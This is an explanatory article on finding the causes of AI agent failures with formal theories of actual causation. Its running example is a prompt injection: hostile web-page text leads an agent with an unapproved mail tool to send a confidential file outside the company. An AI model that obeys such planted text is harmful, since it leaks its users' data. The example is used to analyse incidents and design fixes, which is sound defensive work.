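# Root-cause analysis of harmful AI behaviour: actual causation and necessary factors

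## What it means to ask for the cause of an AI failure

Root-cause analysis of harmful AI behaviour is the attempt to find out why an AI system caused harm and what would have to change to prevent it from happening again. An analyst starts from an incident, lists the conditions that held at the time, and works out which of them the harm depended on. Analysts draw on the theory of actual causation, which philosophers and computer scientists developed to solve puzzles about the causes of single events, and on experiments that change one condition at a time.

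Finding the cause of an AI failure is hard because several conditions are usually present at once. An AI agent, which uses tools such as a browser or a mail program to carry out a task over many steps, may have vague instructions, too much access and hostile input in a single run, and any of these could look like the cause.

### Two questions

People who ask why an agent failed may want to know what caused this particular failure or what tends to cause failures of this kind. Philosophers call the first an actual or token cause and the second a type cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives an example of each: "The drought caused the famine" is about one drought and one famine, while "Drowsy driving causes crashes" is about drowsy driving in general. *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues, 2026), which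 applies the theory of causation to software bugs, describes the study of actual causes as backward-looking and the study of type causes as forward-looking.

Good evidence about what a cause does in general can leave open whether it produced a particular outcome. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) shows how much it can leave open. Suppose Ann has a headache, and in a large randomised trial on people like her, 30% of those who took aspirin recovered, against 12% of those who did not. These figures are all she needs to decide whether to take an aspirin. But if she took one and her headache went away, they don't settle whether the aspirin cured it.

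Let x be the share of people like Ann who would recover with aspirin but not without it. It cannot exceed 30%, because only 30% recover with aspirin. It cannot fall below 18%, because at most 12% would have recovered anyway. Ann is one of the 30% who recover with aspirin, so the probability that the aspirin cured her is x divided by 30%, which is between 60% and 100%. A bigger trial would not narrow the range, because nobody can observe the same headache both with and without the pill. The range also assumes that Ann's decision to take the aspirin was unrelated to how bad her headache was.

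A company would face the same gap if it ran an agent a thousand times with a certain tool and a thousand times without it. It would learn from the two failure rates whether the tool is dangerous, but those rates alone would only put bounds on the chance that the tool caused the failure in the run that did the damage.

### A small model of one incident

Suppose an agent sends a confidential file to someone outside the company. That is the outcome to explain. A factor is a condition that was present when the failure happened and could have been absent or different. Here there are three:

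- M: the agent has a mail tool that needs no human approval.
- A: the user's instruction is ambiguous, and the agent could read it as a request to send the file out.
- W: a web page that the agent visits contains text telling it to send the file.

Write 1 when a factor is present and 0 when it is absent, and let F be the failure. The agent can send the file only if it has the tool, and it will send the file if either the instruction or the web page prompts it to:

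F = M and (A or W)

In the incident all three factors are present, so F = 1.

This is a very small structural causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. It is used to work out what would follow from a change. A fuller model would have more equations, in which M might depend on a setting that an administrator chose, and W on which pages a search returned.

An intervention sets a factor to a chosen value and lets the rest of the system respond as it would. In the model, the analyst replaces the factor's equation with a constant. This differs from selecting past runs in which the factor happened to be absent. Customers who require approval for outgoing mail may also write clearer instructions, so their runs differ in A as well as in M. Switching off the mail tool by intervention changes M but nothing upstream of it.

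The simplest use of an intervention is the but-for test: would the failure still have happened without this factor, everything else being as it was? The idea is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces it to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 of a cause that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". David Lewis built a full theory on it in 1973. The equation gives these answers for the file:

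| Change to the incident | M | A | W | Does the agent send the file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Remove M | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Remove A | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Remove W | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Remove A and W | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

M passes the test. A and W both fail it.

The mail tool is the only item on the list to pass, although many people would call it a background condition, much as they say that striking a match caused the flame and leave out the oxygen. Lewis was dismissive of that distinction, and it matters little to someone trying to prevent a repeat, because an approval step on outgoing mail would have stopped the file whatever prompted the agent to send it. It helps to say "a cause" rather than "the cause". Dawid and colleagues discuss a man with lung cancer who smoked for 20 years beside a polluted road. Both "smoking caused it" and "pollution caused it" may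 be true, so the probabilities of the two claims can add up to more than one. Similarly, shares of blame for an AI incident need not sum to 100%.

The test also needs a definite alternative. If Ann had not taken two aspirins, she might have taken none, taken three, or used a wet towel instead. "Without the ambiguous instruction" is just as vague. In the table, the alternative is a clear instruction that does not bear on sending the file. If it were an explicit ban on sending files outside, the agent might have ignored the web page too, and A would then have passed the test.

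Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so removing a factor may make a failure unlikely without ruling it out. When chance is involved, Lewis held that an event depends causally on a factor if, without the factor, the event's chance would have been much lower than it actually was. The file example leaves out chance to keep the logic clear.

### Overdetermination and preemption

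Neither A nor W made a difference when tested alone, but the agent would not have sent the file without at least one of them. An investigator who tested factors one at a time and ruled out any that made no difference would rule out both the instruction and the web page, and could not explain why the agent sent the file.

This is overdetermination, in which two or more combinations of factors are present at once and each is enough to produce the failure. Removing one therefore leaves the failure in place. Here the combinations are M with A, and M with W. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) describes a car crash with the same problem. Alice is texting at an intersection and Bob runs a red light. Bob would have caused the accident even if Alice had been paying attention, so the but-for test does not count her texting as a cause, although most people think it is one. Intuition is less helpful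 when the factors are symmetrical, as when several assassins shoot a victim at the same moment. Lewis thought such cases had no clear answer and were poor tests for a theory of causation.

The cause in the file example is easier to identify when the timing is specified. Suppose the agent reads the web page at step 2 and sends the file at once because of it. Had the page been harmless, the agent would have sent the file at step 5 because of the ambiguous instruction. This is called preemption, where one cause produces the failure first and a backup would otherwise have produced it. Here the web page is the preempting cause and the instruction is the backup. Nearly everyone judges that the preempting factor is a cause and the backup is not, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a few dissenters.

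The but-for test misses this because without W the file still goes out, three steps later. W passes the test if we redefine the outcome as "the agent sends the file at step 2". But this fix fails whenever the backup would have produced the outcome at the same moment as the real cause, and philosophers have built such cases.

The equation F = M and (A or W) does not help either, because it leaves out the order of events and so is equally true of the overdetermined incident and the preempted one. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs more variables, such as one for sending at step 2 and another for sending at step 5, and a definition of actual cause that uses them. Rival definitions differ in how they use them. The answer also depends on the model. According to *Causes and Explanations*, which defines actual causes through structural equations, a claim that C caused E holds only relative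 to a particular model, and two closely related models can give opposite answers.

### Why watching is not enough

A transcript records what an agent read, wrote and did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) state in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone who labels a failure by reading the finished transcript cannot tell a cause of it from something that merely occurred alongside it. In the preempted case, the transcript would show the agent opening the web page and then mailing the file. That order suggests the page was the cause, but the agent also had the ambiguous instruction in front of it the whole time, and the order of events does not show which of the two it acted on. The transcript also would not show what the agent would have done at step 5, because step 5 never happened.

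Collecting many incidents does not solve the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied ActBench, a set of 24,000 agent runs for safety research, and found that in 84.9% of 9,199 successful attacks, the malicious text had reached the agent in a response from a service. This figure mostly reflected how the benchmark's makers had built the benchmark, rather than where agents are weak, because 84.6% of the labelled test tasks delivered the text that way. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is compatible with no difference.

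*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) was an early argument for experimenting on AI agents. The DeepMind team studied small agents in grid worlds and treated each agent as a black box. Their main tool was a simulator that could rewind a run, change something, and run a new branch from that point. They wrote the agent and its surroundings as fixed functions of the previous state and a random seed, so the same seed always gave the same run.

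Their clearest experiment used a T-shaped maze with a grass or sand floor and a reward pill at one end of the crossbar. One agent had trained only on mazes where the floor type always matched the side that held the pill, and another had trained on every combination of floor and side. The researchers first observed both agents in mazes with that match, where they behaved almost identically, each going left 99.6% of the time when the pill was on the left. Then the researchers set the pill's position independently of the floor. The broadly trained agent still went left for a left-hand pill 99.6% of the time, but the narrowly trained one did so only 53.6% of the time because it had been following the floor.

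The mathematics shows where observation goes astray. What an observer measures is

P(go left | pill left) = Σ P(go left | floor, pill left) × P(floor | pill left)

with the sum running over the two floor types. Under intervention the last term changes:

P(go left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(go left | floor, pill left) × P(floor)

Here "do" marks a value that the analyst has set. In the first line, a left-hand pill always comes with its matching floor, so the agent gets credit for tracking the pill. In the second line, both floors get their normal weight, and the agent no longer gets that credit.

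Observation alone can also miss a real cause. In another of the grid worlds, a reward lay behind a door that was sometimes closed, and one agent picked up the key only when it needed to. Its success rate was about the same with the key (97.4%) as without it (98.9%), so the key seemed irrelevant. When the researchers kept the agent from taking the key, its success rate fell to 49.7%. In other cases, observation gives no evidence either way. Two agents stepped left or right together, one leading and the other usually copying, and from watching them, each was equally likely to be the leader. The researchers forced the red agent to go left. If the blue agent went right, the probability that blue was the leader rose from 50% to 82%.

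These experiments mostly answer the general question of what tends to drive an agent's behaviour. For a single run, the analyst can use the simulator to return to the same state with the same seed, remove one factor, and see the other outcome, which Ann could never do. Without a simulator, the analyst has to infer that outcome. Déletang and colleagues tried this too, using one observed run of an unknown agent that had picked up a red reward. They trained two reference agents, one that sought red and one that sought green, and used them to estimate a 99.2% probability that the unknown agent would have taken red if a different door had been open. They acknowledge that nobody can check such a claim directly, and that it means little unless the unknown agent resembles the reference agents.

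They also acknowledge other limits. Someone has to think of the right hypothesis before testing it, which is easy in a toy maze, where a suspicious floor stands out, but much harder elsewhere. They did not know how to automate that step and reported no confidence intervals. Later tools apply the approach to language-model agents. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), for example, resamples a single step of a run and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts.

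### Reproducing a failure and preventing it

An analyst who can run every experiment still has to decide what the explanation is for. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reproduction, which means finding conditions that are enough to make the failure happen again, from avoidance, which means finding changes that would have prevented it. In its example, a simulated car steered by a neural network crashes on a track full of obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 alone are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore does not prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 are still there. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although a track with only those two obstacles would not produce a crash.

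For the leaked file, M and W are enough to reproduce the failure, and so are M and A. To prevent it, someone must remove M, or else both A and W. (The next section gives these groups their formal names, sufficient sets and necessary sets.)

Confusing the two aims can lead to a fix that passes its test but fails in use. Suppose an engineer rebuilds the incident with the mail tool, the hostile web page and a clean instruction, and the agent sends the file. The engineer adds a filter that strips hostile text from web pages and runs the test again, and this time the agent doesn't send the file. But A is 0 in the test, and in the original setting, where A is still 1, the agent sends the file despite the filter.

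## Finding the factor that every sufficient cause shares

The two groups of factors that can reproduce the leaked file, M with A and M with W, are sufficient sets. The factors in a sufficient set together produce the failure, but would not if any one of them were removed. The mail tool, M, is in both sets. A factor that belongs to every sufficient set is a necessary factor, because the failure cannot happen without it. Removing that one factor would have stopped the failure, no matter how many sufficient sets were present.

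The requirement that every member be needed for sufficiency applies to each set separately, as Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*. One failure can therefore have several sufficient sets, possibly of different sizes.

### A house fire and a set of pies

The idea has two sources, one in philosophy and one in epidemiology. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie described experts who blame a house fire on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, since the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right spot. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were together enough to cause the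 fire, and the last two would not have been enough without the short circuit. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

The word "necessary" in that phrase is easy to misread. It means that the rest of the group would not produce the result without this member. The result could still come about in some other way. Mackie's formula makes this clearer. A factor C is an INUS condition of a result P when

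P happens exactly when (C and X) or Y

where X is the rest of C's group, Y covers the other sufficient groups, and neither C nor X is enough alone. For the leaked file, take W as C. Then X is M, and Y is "M and A". The web page is an INUS condition of the leak, and by the same reasoning so is the ambiguous instruction.

M is also an INUS condition, but it appears on both sides of the "or". Mackie allowed for this and gave yellow fever as an example. The virus alone is not sufficient, because some people are immune, but it is part of every sufficient condition for the disease. He thought people sometimes mark the difference by saying "the cause", as when they call the virus the cause of yellow fever but say only that eating sweets causes tooth decay.

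In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published a similar model, which epidemiologists draw as pies. Each pie is one sufficient set and each slice is one factor. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) shows three pies for one disease, where a slice may appear in one, two or all three. A slice that appears in every pie is a necessary cause. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the example of the tuberculosis bacterium, which is in every pie for tuberculosis but never makes up a whole pie. Other diseases may have no such slice. According to an *Educational note* on types of causes, contraceptive pills and smoking may both contribute to a heart attack in a younger woman, while an older man may have a heart attack without either.

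These medical examples are about diseases in general. Someone investigating a single incident needs only the sufficient sets that were present at the time. Mackie called a factor necessary *post factum*, or after the fact, if it belongs to every one of those sets. In his example, a cricket team's wicket-keeper, the player who catches balls behind the batsman, is also a good batsman. He is injured, so he doesn't bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a vital catch. His missed innings and the dropped catch were each enough to lose the match, so neither passes the but-for test. The injury does pass, because it caused both.

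Likewise, the mail tool was necessary for this leak, because the agent had no other way to send the file, but it is not necessary for leaks in general. In another company, the agent might have an upload tool and leak files without using mail.

### Listing the sets and intersecting them

The method has three steps:

1. List the factors that were present and could have been absent.
2. Start with none of them present and try every combination, smallest first. Keep a combination if it produces the failure and contains no smaller combination that does.
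3. Find the factors that all the kept combinations share.

In the case of the leaked file, no single factor causes the leak. M and A together cause it, as do M and W. A and W do not, because the agent then has no means of sending anything. All three together also cause the leak, but the analyst discards that combination because it contains smaller ones that are already sufficient. That leaves {M, A} and {M, W}, which share only M.

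The first step takes some judgement. Nobody gets septicaemia without having blood, as *Questions on causality and responsibility arising from an outbreak of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* observes, but nobody calls blood the cause. The agent could not have leaked the file if nobody had switched it on, and an analyst who put that on the list would find it in every sufficient set. Mackie dealt with this through what he called a causal field, the background that the investigator holds fixed. If the question is why this agent leaked a file on this run and not on others, then its being switched on belongs to the field and cannot be an answer. Mackie admitted that the line between field and factor is largely arbitrary. (Leaving out a factor that does matter is a different problem, which a later section covers.)

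The second step can take a lot of computation. Three factors give 8 combinations, and 20 give more than a million. But an analyst who has found only some of the sufficient sets can still narrow the search, because each further set can only shrink the intersection. In the simulated crash that Yaacov and colleagues studied, the sufficient sets {3, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6} share obstacles 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 6 prevents the crash because it is the obstacle the car hits, and Yaacov and colleagues set this answer aside as uninteresting. Obstacle 5 is only a candidate, because another sufficient set may not include it. Running the simulation once without obstacle 5 would show whether removing it prevents the crash.

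### Why the shared factor prevents the failure

*Unraveling Causality*, a review of methods in epidemiology, separates sufficient-cause models, which address why something happens, from counterfactual models, which address what would happen if something changed. The method above is of the sufficient-cause kind because it builds the failure up from nothing, whereas a fix takes something away from the full incident, which makes its effect a counterfactual question. Connecting the two kinds of model requires an assumption.

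The assumption is that the failure is monotone, meaning that adding a factor never undoes it. The leaked file satisfies this. Giving the agent a tool, an ambiguous instruction or a hostile page can make it send the file, but none of them can stop it. For a monotone failure, the following holds:

*Removing a group of factors R prevents the failure exactly when R contains at least one member of every sufficient set.*

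The proof has two halves. First, suppose that R contains no factor from some sufficient set. Removing R leaves that set complete, and the set is enough to produce the failure on its own. Because the failure is monotone, the other remaining factors cannot prevent it, so the failure still happens.

If the failure still happens after R is removed, the remaining factors produce it. A smallest combination of them that produces the failure is a sufficient set, because nothing smaller inside it does. None of its members is in R, so R misses a sufficient set. Together, the two halves show that a removal fails exactly when it misses a sufficient set, which is equivalent to the claim.

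A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. It is minimal if removing any of its members would leave some set in the collection without one. A necessary set is a minimal group of factors whose joint removal prevents the failure. So for monotone failures, the necessary sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets.

M alone hits both {M, A} and {M, W}. A group without M needs A to hit the first set and W to hit the second. The necessary sets are therefore {M} and {A, W}, which matches the table of removals in the previous section.

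In a monotone failure, a factor therefore passes the but-for test exactly when it belongs to every sufficient set. An analyst who only wants the necessary factors can skip the list of combinations and remove the factors one at a time, which takes three tests here instead of eight. The full list is still useful because it shows why A and W failed the test and that removing both would prevent the failure.

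Conversely, the sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the necessary sets. To hit both {M} and {A, W}, a set needs M and either A or W. An engineer who knew every minimal fix could work out every minimal combination of factors that produces the failure. A factor therefore belongs to some sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some necessary set, a result that *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives for classifiers. If the analyst had listed the agent's display language and found it in no sufficient set, it would be in no minimal fix either.

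### Faulty circuits and classifiers

Raymond Reiter proved a theorem of this form for faulty equipment in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987). One of his examples is a full adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1. The faulty circuit outputs 1 and 0 instead.

Reiter looked for conflict sets, groups of components that cannot all be working, given what the circuit did. The wrong sum digit means gates X1 and X2 cannot both be working, and the wrong carry digit means X1, A2 and O1 cannot all be working. A diagnosis is a minimal group of components whose failure would explain the output, and Reiter proved that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. Here the diagnoses are {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}. X1 is in both conflict sets, so a fault in that gate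 alone could explain both wrong digits.

Conflict sets correspond to sufficient sets, and diagnoses to necessary sets. Reiter did not have to assume monotonicity, because his setting guarantees it. If the observed output contradicts the assumption that X1 and X2 work, it also contradicts the assumption that X1, X2 and A1 all work. Monotonicity is not guaranteed in an AI system.

He also gave a procedure for finding the hitting sets. For the leaked file, it starts with {M, A} and tries each member in turn. M also hits {M, W}, so {M} is a hitting set. A misses {M, W}, so the procedure adds a member of that set. Adding M gives {A, M}, which it discards because it contains {M}. Adding W gives {A, W}, which is a hitting set. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, although *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice.

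Reiter also justified intersecting only a few sets. Anyone looking for a single faulty component can intersect the conflict sets found so far and then test each component that remains.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) applies Reiter's theorem to explanations of machine-learning predictions. An abductive explanation answers "why this prediction?" with a minimal set of input features that guarantees it. A contrastive explanation answers "why not another?" with a minimal set of features that can be changed to get a different prediction. The paper proves that the explanations of each kind are the minimal hitting sets of the explanations of the other kind. Researchers had previously treated the two kinds as mostly unrelated.

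The paper's running example is a small decision tree that predicts whether a user will read something or skip it. The tree predicts "read" if the item is short and either starts a new thread or has a known author, which has the same form as the equation for the leaked file. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, the paper gives {short, new thread} as the only abductive explanation, but it misses {short, known author}. If {short, new thread} were the only one, the theorem would imply that changing the thread from new to old is enough to change the prediction. In fact the tree would still predict "read", because the author is known. Given both abductive explanations, the contrastive explanations are {short} and {new thread, known author}.

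Predictions by real classifiers can have many more explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues trained models made of many small decision trees on six datasets and listed every abductive explanation for every prediction. The average number per prediction ranged from 1.8 on the Lending dataset to 59.2 on German. A tool that reports one explanation may therefore leave out dozens of others, and a feature in the one it reports may be missing from the rest. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms for deciding whether a feature occurs in every explanation of a prediction, or in at least one.

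Ignatiev and colleagues noted that a feature is in every abductive explanation exactly when changing it alone can change the prediction. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to tell real images of handwritten digits from computer-generated ones, and this property helped them find a flaw in the data. For a real image of a 6, many of the pixels that could change the prediction alone were at the edge, far from the digit. The generator sometimes left a few grey pixels there, which real images rarely had, and the classifier had learned to rely on them.

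### When the sufficient sets share nothing

Suppose that the agent also has an upload tool, U, that needs no approval and can send the file out just as well as mail. The equation becomes

F = (M or U) and (A or W)

There are now four sufficient sets: {M, A}, {M, W}, {U, A} and {U, W}. No factor is in all of them, so removing any one factor leaves the failure in place, and the incident has no single root cause among the factors listed. The minimal hitting sets are {M, U} and {A, W}, so preventing the leak requires either closing both channels or fixing both the instruction and the web page. Removing M and A would not work, because the agent could still follow the web page and upload the file.

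Mackie discussed a similar case, in which lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws a lit cigarette into it. Neither the lightning nor the cigarette was necessary for the fire, even after the fact, but at least one of them had to occur. Like Lewis, Mackie thought there was no clear answer to whether either one was the cause. The NESS test, a relative of the INUS condition that a later section covers, counts both as causes. Someone trying to prevent another barn fire doesn't have to settle this question, because they need to guard against both lightning and cigarettes.

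An empty intersection may also mean that the list of factors leaves out an earlier cause. If someone investigating the cricket match had listed only the missing batsman and the dropped catch, the two sufficient sets would have had nothing in common. The investigator would find the injury only by asking what caused both. The mail and upload tools might likewise both skip approval because of one company-wide setting, and changing it would close both channels. However, if a list includes both the setting and the tools, some of its factors depend on others, and the method must be applied to them with more care.

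### When adding a factor can undo the failure

Not every failure is monotone. Consider a variation on the incident in which the agent always has the mail tool and the instruction is always clear. The factors are now:

- a: a web page contains text telling the agent to send the file.
- b: a filter strips such text from web pages.
- c: a debug setting switches the filter off.

The agent sends the file when only a is present, but not when only a and b are present, because the filter works. It also sends the file when all three are present, as happened in the incident.

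If we start with no factors and add them, we find one sufficient set for the failure, {a}. All three factors together do not count as a second set, because they include a. The method therefore reports a, the web page, as the only necessary factor. But removing c, the debug setting, would also have prevented the leak, because the filter would have come back on. The debug setting therefore passes the but-for test even though it belongs to no sufficient set.

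Without monotonicity, the first half of the proof fails. Removing c leaves the sufficient set {a} complete, but a remaining factor, b, now prevents the failure. The second half, that removing at least one factor from each sufficient set prevents the failure, still holds because it does not use monotonicity. An analyst who has found all the sufficient sets but wrongly assumes monotonicity may therefore overlook a fix or remove more than was needed, but will not recommend a removal that leaves the failure in place.

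The but-for test can also reveal, with little work, that a failure is not monotone. In a monotone failure, any factor that passes the test must be in every sufficient set. So if a factor passes but is missing from a known sufficient set, as c is missing from {a}, the failure is not monotone.

A stronger definition of sufficiency restores the link by requiring that a set produce the failure whatever the other factors are, not just when they are all absent. The set {a} no longer qualifies, because adding b stops the leak. The set {a, c} qualifies, because when the page is present and the filter is switched off, the leak happens whether or not anyone installed a filter. It is the only sufficient set, and its minimal hitting sets, {a} and {c}, are the two fixes that work.

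Ignatiev and colleagues use this definition. It works because, if removing R prevents the failure, the factors outside R do not guarantee it, so every sufficient set must include a member of R. Conversely, if every sufficient set includes a member of R, the factors outside R cannot guarantee the failure, so removing some or all of R must prevent it.

In their introduction, Yaacov and colleagues describe sufficiency as meaning that the failure persists whatever else changes. Their formal definition is weaker, because it tests a set of obstacles only on an otherwise empty track. They claim that neither kind of explanation can be deduced from the other. This is true under the formal definition because a driving system need not be monotone, so an extra obstacle might make the car swerve away from the one it would have hit. Under the stronger definition, a complete list of either kind of explanation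 would determine the other. Language-model agents may also fail to be monotone, since an agent might follow one suspicious instruction but refuse when it sees two.

The weaker definition is still better for reproducing a failure. An engineer who wants to reproduce the leak on a test machine needs only the hostile page, {a}. The stronger definition suits prevention, but with ten other factors, it requires up to 1,024 tests for each candidate set instead of one.

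Analysts can sometimes avoid the problem by describing the factors differently. Mackie counted the lack of a sprinkler as part of what caused the house fire. Similarly, an analyst could replace b and c with a single factor, "no working filter". The leak then happens exactly when that factor and the hostile page are both present, so the condition is monotone and removing either factor prevents the leak. This description is less detailed because it leaves out that a debug setting had switched the filter off.

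The phrase "whatever the other factors are" can also cover combinations that could never occur. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that this definition suits features that vary independently. When some combinations are impossible, ignoring this can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations.

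## How definitions of actual causation differ

Preventing the leak requires removing either M or both A and W. That leaves open whether the ambiguous instruction and the web page caused the leak. Anyone who has to write the incident report or settle a claim for damages needs an answer, and it would be odd to answer that neither made a difference, because the agent had no other reason to send the file. Formal definitions of actual causation are meant to give a better answer. They all count M as a cause, but they differ on factors that fail the but-for test.

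### The Halpern-Pearl conditions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published an influential definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, in *Causes and Explanations*. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed it again and made it simpler. Each version takes a structural causal model, the values that its variables actually had, and a candidate cause X, which may be one factor or several together. X is an actual cause of the outcome if it meets three conditions:

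- AC1: X and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: the outcome depends on X, perhaps only in altered circumstances.
- AC3: no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Without it, if dropping a match caused a fire, then dropping the match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The versions differ only in AC2, which is a but-for test that the analyst may run with some other variables set to chosen values. In the 2005 version it has two parts:

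- (a) The analyst can find values for some of the other variables such that, with those values in place, changing X would have prevented the outcome.
- (b) While X keeps its actual value, the outcome still happens, whether the analyst makes all of those changes or only some of them, and even if the analyst holds any of the remaining variables at their actual values.

Part (b) excludes factors that part (a) alone would wrongly count as causes. Suppose a prisoner dies if one guard loads a second guard's gun and the second guard shoots, or if a third guard shoots. The first guard loads the gun, but the second does not shoot and the third does, so the loading did not kill the prisoner. The death would have depended on the loading if the second guard had shot and the third had not, and the 2001 version, whose part (b) was weaker, therefore counted the loading as a cause. The 2005 version requires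 the prisoner to die even if the analyst makes only some of these imagined changes. If the analyst removes only the third guard's shot, the prisoner lives, so the loading is not a cause.

In the 2015 version, the analyst may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Part (b) is then unnecessary, because fixing those variables changes nothing if X also keeps its actual value.

For the leaked file, F = M and (A or W), and all three factors are present. M passes the plain but-for test, so it is a cause under all three versions of the definition. Halpern proves this for any single factor that passes the test.

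Under the 2005 version, A is a cause. With W set to 0, the agent sends the file if and only if A is present. With A present, the agent still sends the file when W is set back to 1, so part (b) holds. W is a cause by the same reasoning.

Under the 2015 version, the analyst may not set W to 0, because its actual value was 1. With W held at 1, the agent sends the file whether or not A is present, so A alone is not a cause. A and W together are a cause, because removing both prevents the leak and removing only one does not. Halpern calls each member of such a group "part of" a cause. M and A together are not a cause, because M alone is already a cause and AC3 rules out the larger group.

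The causes under the 2015 version, {M} and {A, W}, are the same as the necessary sets from the previous section. The two always match when no factor depends on another, because the other factors then keep their actual values whether or not we hold them fixed. AC2 therefore only requires that changing the group would have prevented the failure, and AC3 requires the group to be minimal.

For a monotone failure in such a model, the causes under the 2005 version are the factors that belong to at least one sufficient set. If A is in a sufficient set, the analyst can remove every factor outside that set, and the failure then depends on A. As the previous section noted, the factors that belong to some sufficient set are also those that belong to some necessary set, so the two versions identify the same factors here. The versions differ in whether A is a cause or part of one.

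Halpern sees merit in both the older versions and the 2015 version. Many people would call lightning a cause of a forest fire even if an arsonist's match would have started the fire anyway, which favours the older versions. But those versions treat this case the same as one where the fire needed both the lightning and the match, while the 2015 version distinguishes the two.

The choice of variables can matter more than the choice of version. Add a variable V, meaning that the web page prompted the agent and the instruction did not:

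V = W and not A

F = M and (A or V)

This model predicts a leak for the same combinations of M, A and W as before. In the incident, V is 0. If V stays at 0 and A is removed, the agent doesn't send the file, so A is now a cause by itself, even under the 2015 version. W is no longer even part of a cause. Halpern builds the same model for a forest fire and defends the result, arguing that someone who includes V has chosen to ask only whether A was responsible. But in a dispute between suppliers, the company that made the browsing tool could use this model to argue that the web page was not a cause, and no test that switches M, A and W on and off would reveal a fault in the model.

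### The NESS test

Lawyers had run into overdetermination long before. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law*, and later Richard Wright developed a test that Wright named NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all present and together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without that factor.

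A passes the NESS test because of the set {M, A}, W passes because of {M, W}, and M passes because of either set, so all three are causes of the leak. As with Mackie's INUS condition, a NESS cause only has to be necessary to one sufficient set. A necessary factor has to be in every sufficient set, and only M is.

The NESS test and the Halpern-Pearl definition are closely related. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, formalized the NESS test and gave conditions under which the formal version is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition. All of Halpern and Pearl's examples meet those conditions.

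The philosopher Sander Beckers wrote another formal version. As Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, sets it out, a set of values is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome follows whatever values all the other variables take. X directly NESS-causes Y if three things hold:

- X, Y and the other members of some set all actually happened.
- The set, including X, is sufficient for Y.
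- The set without X is not sufficient for Y.

X NESS-causes Y if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from X to Y. These chains matter when a model includes steps between a factor and the failure, and a model needs such steps to represent preemption.

### Preemption

In the preempted version of the incident, the web page prompts the agent at step 2, before the instruction can do so at step 5. Let E mean that the agent sends the file early, at step 2, and L that it sends it late, at step 5:

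E = M and W

L = M and A and not E

F = E or L

With M, A and W all present, E is 1 and L is 0. This has the same structure as the standard example in the field, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first.

Under the 2015 version, the web page is a cause because if the analyst holds L at 0, its actual value, and removes W, then E becomes 0 and the file stays inside. The instruction is not a cause, because removing it does not change E, whichever variables the analyst holds at their actual values. It is not part of a cause either, since W is enough without it.

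The 2005 version gives the same answers, but only because of part (b). If the analyst sets W to 0, the leak depends on the instruction, so part (a) holds. But part (b) requires the leak to happen even if L goes back to its actual value of 0. It fails because there is no leak when E and L are both 0.

The NESS test also gives the right answer for this incident. W and M together guarantee E, M alone does not, and E guarantees F. A chain therefore runs from the page to the leak, while no such chain starts from the instruction.

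The NESS test gives the wrong result when the page is harmless and the agent sends the file at step 5. W is then 0, which guarantees that E is 0. M and A alone do not guarantee L, but they do when E is also 0, and L guarantees F. The test therefore counts the harmless page as a cause of the leak. Beckers found the same fault in a story about two assassins, where the test counts one assassin's failure to shoot as a cause of the victim's death.

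His remedy, the counterfactual NESS definition, requires X to NESS-cause the outcome along some path. X must also have an alternative value that would not have NESS-caused the outcome along that path or any path using only some of its variables. The hostile page counts as a cause because it acts along W, E, F, whereas a harmless page would act along W, E, L, F, which includes the extra variable L. The harmless page does not count as a cause because its alternative, the hostile page, acts along W, E, F, and all of those variables are on the harmless page's path.

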